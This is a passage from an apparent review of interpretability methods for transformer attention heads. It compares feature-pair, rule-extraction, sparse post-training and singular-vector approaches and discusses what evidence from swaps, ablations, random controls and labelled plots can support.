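The criteria measure how concentrated a feature's attention is, not what the feature represents, so the counts don't show how many specialists encode a category or a binding. But Liu and Deng separate features tied to a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", from the rest. In Gemma 2, features without such a group generally interacted more strongly with queries and keys. In the early layers of Llama, the relation could be reversed. A binding tag would belong to the features without a word group, because no set of words corresponds to "second pair in this text". The Gemma result is consistent with such tags but doesn't show that they exist.

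### Turning pairs into rules

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) look for rules that describe an attention head in general, whereas a list of feature pairs describes only one prompt. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and used existing autoencoders for the inputs. They then tried to predict each output feature from the input features.

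Every key feature gets two kinds of score. The attention score is its product with a query feature. The value score is the amount by which the key feature, once the head has read it, raises or lowers the output feature. From these the researchers derive three types of rule:

- In a skip-gram rule, a key feature attracts attention and raises the output. In their illustration, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
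- In an absence rule, a key feature attracts attention but lowers the output. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses "English". Since attention weights sum to one, "Montreal" also takes attention away from other cities in the text.
- In a counting rule, the output depends on how often a feature occurs. One feature in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

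Although an attention head averages the tokens it reads, it can count copies of a word if a fixed token, such as the first one in the text, always competes for attention. Suppose this token and every copy of "games" have the same score, and the head ignores everything else. One copy then receives half of the attention and three copies together receive three quarters, so the total attention on "games" increases with the number of copies.

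The rule about Canadian cities depends on a category, but it is only an illustration. The rules the researchers show from the first layer consist mostly of individual words. For example, one feature activates when "If" is followed by "then", and another activates on web addresses unless "twitter" appears in the text.

Friedman and colleagues report that about 100 skip-gram rules are enough to describe most features well. They tested whether the rules could distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from an equal number that didn't activate it at all. This is easier than predicting activity in ordinary text, where weak activations also occur and most features are inactive most of the time. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules worked less well. When pairs were selected by their measured importance on a small training set rather than by weights, fewer rules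 correctly predicted more of the active cases but produced more false alarms.

Absence rules appear to be common, but it is unclear how common, because the paper puts the share of features at more than a quarter in its abstract, more than a third in its introduction, and a majority in its results section. Between 5% and 25% of examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained a feature that suppressed the output. When a word that triggers this feature was added repeatedly to the start of a text, each copy lowered the output further. Reading the texts in which a feature is active would probably not reveal an absence rule, because the suppressing word tends to be missing from those texts.

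The number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary size, so a dictionary of 25,000 features would give 625 million pairs for each head. To make the search manageable, the researchers first keep the 100 key features with the highest value scores, then pick the 100 best query features for each, which leaves 10,000 pairs. This assumes that the features a head copies are also the features that attract its attention.

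Binding violates this assumption. To find the jam's box, a head should attend to "Z" because of a tag for the second pair or for jam, and then copy the letter. The tag would have a high attention score but could have a low value score, and the first step would then discard it. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge the problem, giving the example of a head that selects a token by position and copies its meaning. The method is therefore likely to miss binding features even where the autoencoder has found them. Filter heads may cause the same problem if they select an item by category but mainly copy which item it is.

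### Changing the attention layer itself

These methods keep the original heads, although a head may not be the right unit of analysis. Luger and colleagues found one head that does three apparently unrelated jobs. It links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the parts of long words, and attends from one line break to the previous one. Conversely, several heads might share a single job.

Three kinds of learned replacement are meant to separate a head's different jobs. The first is a sparse autoencoder trained on the attention layer's output. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, presents preliminary work on the second, multi-token transcoders, which learn features that combine the original heads' attention patterns. The third, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), also learns new queries and keys, which groups of features share. Luger and colleagues point out that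 in all three, each feature writes to a single direction of the output. The features can separate a head's unrelated jobs if those jobs write in different directions.

This design is less suited to a head that copies whatever it has selected. Luger and colleagues expect such behaviour to split into many learned features, though it might be better understood as one. This would probably happen with a filter head that could pass on "peach", "bus" or "violin", and the single condition "is a fruit" might then appear in the queries of many units. The query-key interaction also still uses many directions after the replacements, so a researcher would have to decompose it separately. Training autoencoders on queries and keys independently wouldn't be enough because, as *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* argues, they might identify the concepts on each side but not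 which keys matter to which queries.

Another approach changes the model to make it easier to interpret. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, give every connection between two tokens in a head a gate, which is open with probability σ(q·k), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates:

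minimise Σ (expected open gates), subject to prediction loss ≤ τ.

The limit τ is slightly above the original model's loss. When the loss exceeds τ, training puts more weight on prediction. Otherwise, it puts more weight on closing gates. In GPT-2, 0.22% of connections stayed open and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, 0.44% stayed open and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. On a copying task, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original.

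The main example uses the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, which ends with an opening quotation mark. In the sparse GPT-2, five heads carried 80% of the influence of the features for "large" on the answer "small", while the original model needed more than 40 heads to carry the same share. The five heads attend from the final token to "large". According to the text, both "large" features and "opposite" features contribute to the key, and features for words in quotation marks contribute to the query. According to a figure caption, however, the "large" and "opposite" features activate the query.

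If the text is right, an earlier layer has copied "opposite" to "large", which is possible because "opposite" comes first. The key would then combine a feature for the word's size category with information about its role in the sentence. Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with the example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. But in that example, Kamath and colleagues weakened "opposite" features in the query, so the models may divide the information differently between query and key.

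The sparse model is also organised differently from the original. On two tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in both models. The strongest individual connections overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The researchers regard this reorganisation as intended, but it means that finding a category feature in the sparse model wouldn't establish that the original model relies on it.

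### Singular vectors of the weights

Singular value decomposition can be applied directly to B = W_QᵀW_K, the matrix that determines a head's scores apart from scaling and rotary encoding. The score then becomes

xᵀBy = Σ_i σ_i (x·u_i)(v_i·y).

Each query direction pairs with only one key direction, so a head with 128 dimensions needs at most 128 terms, compared with hundreds of millions of possible feature pairs. This approach also doesn't require training a dictionary.

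*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) uses singular vectors to trace how GPT-2 completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to the park and Mary gives a ball to someone. The correct completion is "John". The traces reveal redundant paths through the model and some of the features the attention heads use to communicate.

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the part of this communication that causes a head to attend to a token. They search for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace for which the head would not have attended to the token if those components had written nothing in that subspace. Because tokens compete for attention, they use relative attention, which is a token's logit minus the average logit of the other tokens. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first token has a relative attention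 of 1.5.

Relative attention is linear, so one can divide it among components and singular directions, which isn't possible for softmax weights. It is also always positive when a token gets more than an equal share of the attention, because the average of the exponentials of the scores is at least as large as the exponential of the average score. A token with an above-average exponential must therefore have an above-average score. Relative attention also takes account of competing tokens, which the feature pairs for a single token leave out.

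The method identifies which components influence a head's attention and through which directions, but a person must still work out what those directions represent. The sentence about Mary and John tests whether the model can find the name that occurs only once, which involves neither a semantic category nor an attribute assigned to an entity. Sen Sharma and colleagues transplanted singular components that do concern categories, but they selected those components with questions about categories, so they too had named the property in advance.

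Individual singular vectors may also be hard to name because the vectors on each side are at right angles to one another, whereas features need not be. Suppose a head matches two features equally strongly, with unit directions d_1 and d_2 on both sides, so that B = d_1 d_1ᵀ + d_2 d_2ᵀ. If d_1·d_2 = 0.6, the singular values are 1.6 and 0.4, and the singular vectors point along d_1 + d_2 and d_1 − d_2, so each combines both features. If the features are at right angles, the singular values are equal, which again leaves the individual vectors undetermined. In the toy model of Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, singular vectors lined up with features, which suggests that training sometimes avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee that it does so in language models.

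### Cost, coverage and what is left over

Singular vectors need no training, like contrastive covariance, but the other approaches need at least one trained dictionary or a changed model:

| Method | Training | Property named first? | Feature with several dimensions | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance | None | Yes | One subspace with a measured rank | Parts of the score outside the chosen subspaces |
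| Autoencoder feature pairs | A dictionary for each layer | No | Usually several separate features | Reconstruction error and many small terms |
| Extracted rules | Dictionaries for inputs and head outputs | No | Several alternative rules | Pairs that the search discards |
| Learned replacements | New features for the attention layer | No | Query-key interactions remain complex | Differences from the original layer |
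| Sparse post-training | 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo-7B on one H100 processor | No | Needs a further method | How the original model works |
| Singular vectors | None | No | Several vectors, possibly mixed with other features | Nothing if all terms are kept, but the terms have no names |

Building a dictionary is easier to justify when researchers have many questions about the same model, because they can reuse it for each one. Contrastive covariance needs a new set of matched prompts for every property.

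Reconstruction error affects attention scores twice, once through the query and once through the key. If the features accounted for 90% of each vector in the directions that matter, pairs of features would account for only 81% of the score. Errors also make it harder to trace a feature back to its source. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully determine how the model computes "correct answer" because too much of the information from other tokens was in the error terms.

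Order would probably be harder for an autoencoder to represent as a single feature than a category such as fruit, because Lee and colleagues found that order is spread over more than one direction. The autoencoder might use a separate feature for each place in a list, such as "first pair" and "second pair", and a researcher who saw only the list of pairs could miss that these features belong together.

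To look for such connections, Luger and colleagues took the "correct answer" feature and searched for other features whose keys point in a similar direction in the same head. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in contexts other than multiple choice. These features were nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, so their similarity appeared only after the head's key matrix projected them. One could run the same search from any feature active at "Z" in the box prompts and check whether its neighbours represent other places in the list or other objects.

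## How well the evidence supports the human labels

Someone who labels a direction in a head's keys "fruit" or "second pair" is claiming both that the model uses the direction and that the direction represents the named property, rather than something that usually accompanies it. Evidence for one claim may do little to support the other. For example, removing a head can ruin a model's answers without showing what the head represents, and a plot can separate fruits from vehicles along a direction that no later component uses.

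### From clusters to ablations

Clusters in a plot are the weakest evidence. They show that vectors from different groups differ, but the difference may not affect a head's attention scores. Alignment between queries and keys is better evidence because the score depends on both, but the aligned direction may contribute very little to the score. For example, a direction that contributes 0.1 to a difference of 5 between two scores hardly affects attention.

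When a direction transfers to unseen items, it probably encodes more than the words researchers used to find it. A direction derived from peaches and plums that also picks out mangoes must carry something all three have in common, but that could be "sweet" rather than "fruit".

A swap that moves attention shows that the head's choice of token depends on the swapped part of the key. This tests only one step of the computation, because the model may not use what the head then copies. A swap that changes the answer tests the remaining steps as well. It is most convincing when researchers predict the new answer in advance, because an intervention that merely disrupts the model, so that it picks one of four wrong items at random, would produce the predicted answer only a quarter of the time.

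When ablating a component destroys an ability, this is the strongest evidence that the model needs the component, but it is poor evidence for the component's label. Removing heads that carry the format of the answer could ruin the answer as thoroughly as removing heads that find the fruit. An intervention that changes the answer in a predicted way is usually better evidence for the label.

The findings on category and binding reach different points on this scale:

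| Evidence | Category | Order | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters in a plot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Queries align with keys | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer to unseen items | Yes, even from objects to professions | Yes, to questions about other objects | To new prompts, but perhaps not to new objects |
| Swap moves attention | Part of it, with about five directions | Part of it, with two or three directions | Part of it, with nine or ten directions |
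| Swap changes the answer | Yes, with whole queries or selected singular components | Yes, with tags in the residual stream; in queries and keys, clearly only in Gemma2-9B | Yes, with the whole residual-stream vector at the last token |
| Ablation destroys the ability | Yes for naming an item, but not for counting | No test of order alone | No test of identity alone |

Most of the fourth row comes from the contrastive-covariance swaps of Lee and colleagues, who measured attention but not the model's answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues measured the answer in their study of filter heads, as did Gur-Arieh and colleagues in their study of the three mechanisms. The third of those mechanisms, the direct pointer, isn't in the table because its support comes almost entirely from changes in the answer.

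The interventions that change the answer also tend to replace more of the model's activity, so they are weaker evidence of where the property lies. The small subspaces are more specific, but there is less evidence that they affect the answer. The main exceptions are the singular components for category and the tag directions in Gemma2-9B. For identity, none of these experiments changed the answer through a small subspace of a head.

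### Attention as an explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace asked whether the words that get the most attention are the ones a prediction depends on. They studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included judging whether a review is positive. The attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much removing the word changes the output. For many texts, Jain and Wallace could also construct very different weights that gave almost the same prediction.

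Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights for one text at a time and left the rest of the network unchanged, although a network learns its attention together with everything else. They therefore trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different attention. Then they gave the attention weights from each network to a simpler model that sees every word without its context. The weights from normal training helped this model more than the alternative ones did, so they contained information about which words matter. On some datasets, however, a network that gave every word equal weight performed about as well as one with learned attention, so attention could hardly explain the predictions there.

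These networks had one attention layer. In a transformer, many heads add to the same residual stream, so it is harder to infer the output from any one head. For example, in Oh and Demberg's experiment on Gemma2-9B, changing the tags in the keys of the boxes moved attention but had almost no effect on which object the model chose.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge the dispute but study why a head attends to a token, which their swaps can show even if attention explains the output badly. The results support the claim that this head searches for the jam's place in the order, but not yet the claim that the model answered Z because of that place. Researchers could test the second claim by repeating the swaps in all nine binding heads at once, so that none can compensate for another, and recording the answer.

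### Swaps that activate a dormant direction

A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a case with two directions. Activations differ along the first, but later components ignore it. The second is dormant, meaning that activations hardly ever vary along it, though later components would respond if they did. A swap along a mixture of the two turns some of the difference along the first direction into a change along the second, which has an effect that doesn't occur in normal use.

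Swapping parts of two keys can change a head's attention even when the difference between the original keys had no influence on the head. Suppose two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the query is (0, 2). Both tokens score 0, because the query is zero in the first coordinate and the keys are zero in the second. If we swap the parts of the keys that lie along the diagonal (1, 1), the keys become (0, −1) and (0, 1). The scores become −2 and 2, so attention moves to the second token.

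Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 small when it completed a sentence with the right name, and in the larger GPT-2 XL when it recalled facts. They had searched for directions that change the output, and such a search can easily find a mixture.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

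The direction along which two groups of keys differ is rarely parallel to the query, so it can nearly always be divided into a part orthogonal to the query, which doesn't affect the attention score, and a parallel part, which does. This division is harmless if the keys also vary along the parallel part in ordinary prompts. A good check is to compare the change in score after a swap with the differences in score that occur without one.

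Contrastive covariance is less prone to this problem because it doesn't search for directions with a large effect. A direction along which matched and mismatched keys never differ contributes nothing to ΔC. In the example, the method would recover only the first coordinate of the keys, and swapping it would leave both scores at 0.

It also helps that the score is linear in the key. Leaving rotary encoding aside, a swap adds q·P(k_b − k_a) to the score of token a and subtracts the same amount from the score of token b, whatever else the keys contain. An unusual combination of parts within a key therefore can't have an extra effect on the score. The combination could affect later computation only through the attention weights, because the swap leaves the values unchanged.

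Sen Sharma and colleagues trained masks that select for a large effect on the answer. But the masks select only among whole heads or fixed singular components, so the optimiser cannot rotate a direction until it includes a dormant one.

### Heads that attend to the right token and do harm

Lee and colleagues chose their heads by where they attend, which doesn't guarantee that the heads help with the task. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this kind of selection in three models that each use about one billion parameters per token. In one of the tasks, variable binding, each of 500 prompts states where two people live and then repeats one of the names, as in "Ann lives in Paris. Joe lives in Rome. Ann lives in". The model has to supply the city.

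In each model, Xu selected the five heads whose attention best matched the expected pattern, from the last token to the correct city, and replaced their outputs with averages. Xu did the same with random heads from the same layers, with heads that attend to the previous token, and with induction heads. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
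|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with all heads | 49.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
| Without the five selected heads | +37.4 | −26.6 | −9.2 |
| Without random heads | −7.6 | +6.0 | about −6 |
| Without previous-token heads | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |
| Without induction heads | −13.8 | −17.6 | about −6 |

In Pythia, removing the five selected heads raised accuracy to 86.4%, and removing any one of them raised it by 13 to 23 points. These heads gave 30–40% of their attention to the correct city and 20–34% to the other, so they barely distinguished the two. Four of them attend mainly to the first token of a text, as many heads do by default. Xu suggests that the output from this default behaviour interfered with the real computation. Xu then excluded heads of this type and selected five others. Removing those lowered accuracy by 16.2 points.

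Xu counts an answer as correct only if the right city is the most probable of all possible next tokens, so the starting figure of 49% does not mean that Pythia was choosing between the two cities at chance. It preferred the right city to the other one in 73.2% of prompts. Part of the improvement could therefore have come from suppressing irrelevant words. But the average gap between the two cities' logits also rose, from 0.39 to about 1.43, so the heads did interfere with the choice between them.

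Excluding heads that attend to the first token isn't a general remedy, because some of them are useful. In OLMo, all five selected heads attended to the first token. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points for three heads, raised it by 13 points for another, and had almost no effect for the fifth. Xu recommends removing heads individually because the result for a group can hide opposite effects. Xu also cautions that the Pythia result is the study's only clear case of harmful selected heads.

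In the other two models, the selected heads helped, but the previous-token heads mattered more, and much more in OLMoE. Selecting heads by their attention to the answer misses those that prepare the information earlier.

The method often finds useful heads. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) selected eight heads that attend from the use of a variable to its definition in code, then tested models on filling in missing variable names. Masking these heads in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lowered accuracy on Python from 89.0% to 85.3%, compared with 88.2% for eight random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 26.5%, compared with 29.5% for random heads. Masking random heads in Llama therefore caused a drop more than half as large as masking the selected ones.

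Lee and colleagues selected their nine binding heads using an attention threshold, which doesn't rule out harmful heads. Removing the nine one by one would be a simple check. This is less of a concern for the filter heads and the heads in Oh and Demberg's circuit, because researchers selected those heads by their effect on the answer.

### Random subspaces as a weak control

Lee and colleagues compared each swap with swaps in random subspaces of the same dimension. This control is easy to outperform when a feature lies in the directions where activations vary most. Order is one such feature, since it appears in the first few principal components of the queries and keys.

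Suppose, for illustration, that the order subspace has three dimensions and accounts for 60% of the variance of the keys in a head with 128 dimensions. Three random directions would account for only about 2.3% on average, so swapping the order subspace would typically change a key about five times as much as the random swap. If the random swap failed to move attention, that would show only that a small change has little effect, and a large change unrelated to order might still move attention.

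A variance-matched control would swap other directions along which the keys vary as much as they do in the order subspace. To find them, one could remove the order subspace from the keys, take the principal components of what remains, and add components until they account for the same variance. If swapping these components moved as much attention, the original result would show only that the head depends on directions along which its keys vary widely. If the swap moved little attention, the original effect would have to come from something specific to the order subspace.

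The control subspace should also match the queries, since variation in the keys has no effect on the attention scores in directions where the queries have no component. But matching its contribution to the score differences would go too far, because a subspace chosen that way would move attention by construction, whatever property it carried.

Even a result that passes this test could be due to distance from the end of the prompt rather than order. Telling the two apart requires different prompts.

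A random control can also be unreliable if it uses only one random set. In another of Xu's tasks, models continued sequences such as the days of the week. Removing five selected heads from OLMo lowered accuracy by 80.5 points, and removing one random set from the same layer lowered it by 40.7, so the selected heads seemed about twice as important. Over ten random sets, the average loss was 57.5 points (standard deviation 18.1), which reduced the ratio to 1.4. The selected heads were all in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads does serious damage, so random heads were a stricter control here than random subspaces.

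### Plots that use the labels twice

Researchers who use labels to choose which dimensions to plot should expect to find groups that match the labels. Zhao and Du published such a plot in August 2026 to show what they call the binding subspace of Qwen2.5-7B. They generated 1,000 random programs with 26 variables, named a to z, and recorded the model's layer 20 activations wherever a program refers to a variable. They trained a sparse linear classifier to predict the variable's name, kept the 30 dimensions with the largest coefficients, and plotted them with UMAP. The variables form clear, separate clusters.

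Zhao and Du do not mention held-out data, so the classifier and the plot probably used the same programs. Reusing the programs favours clusters, but it is unlikely to have created them. If 1,000 vectors of pure noise with several thousand dimensions were divided at random among 26 names, a rough calculation suggests that only about 5% of the variance would lie between the names, even in the dimension that best separated them. With the best 30 dimensions, two vectors with the same name would be almost as far apart as two with different names, and UMAP would show no separate clusters.

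The choice of label is a bigger problem. Zhao and Du record each vector at the token that contains the variable's name, so the vectors for "v" and "l" already differ before the first layer. The vectors could cluster by name even in a model that can't bind anything, and testing on new programs wouldn't change this. Zhao and Du's conclusion that the model represents variables independently of their context may be true, but it doesn't show that the model represents which value a variable has in a particular program.

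A better test would label each reference by something that can't be inferred from its token, such as the variable's value or where it was defined. If "v" equals 7 in one program and 3 in another, the two vectors should fall into different groups. Making the same plot for an untrained model would show how much of the clustering comes from the tokens alone.

Lee and colleagues also rely on labels for their plots, because they use matched and mismatched pairs to find the subspaces. For identity, however, they plot the keys at box labels such as "Z", so a cluster for "jam" must reflect information from elsewhere in the text. For order, the clusters appear even in principal components chosen without labels, which makes the plot more credible. But the keys also vary more widely in the order subspace than in a random one, which makes the random swap a weak control. The identity plot depends more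 on the labels, but the keys' variation in the identity subspace is probably closer to that in a random one.

### The experimenter's unit and the model's

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their features are human-defined and may not match the units a model uses. This mismatch occurred even under the ideal conditions of their toy model, where some heads treated the coordinates of a single built-in property as separate features.

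In language, two labels can also fit the same contrast. Suppose every fruit in a set of prompts is sweet and nothing else is. Sorting the keys by "fruit" or by "sweet" then gives the same pairs, and so the same matrix ΔC. More prompts of this kind wouldn't separate the labels. The prompts would need to include items that fit only one label, such as lemon, which is a fruit but not sweet, and honey, which is sweet but not a fruit.

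A label can still be useful if it doesn't match the unit the model uses. "Fruit" correctly predicts which items a filter head selects across many lists and several languages, and a more exact description might differ only in rare cases. Kamath and colleagues also found category-like features in Claude 3.5 Haiku using sparse autoencoders, which provides some independent support because that method doesn't start from a contrast. But people also named those features after reading examples, so the names could be wrong in the same way.

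In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (quoted at length by thezvi) that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition and that most neurons have one central meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Their dispute is about neurons rather than queries and keys.

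Researchers can test an attention feature's label against a rival label by finding prompts on which the two make different predictions. For example, in lists of nine pairs, the third pair from the start is also the seventh from the end, so a tag labeled "third pair" could equally well encode position from the end. To test this, researchers could record the query for the third pair and move its order component into a prompt with seven pairs. Attention should go to the third pair if the tag encodes position from the start, and to the first pair if it encodes position from the end.
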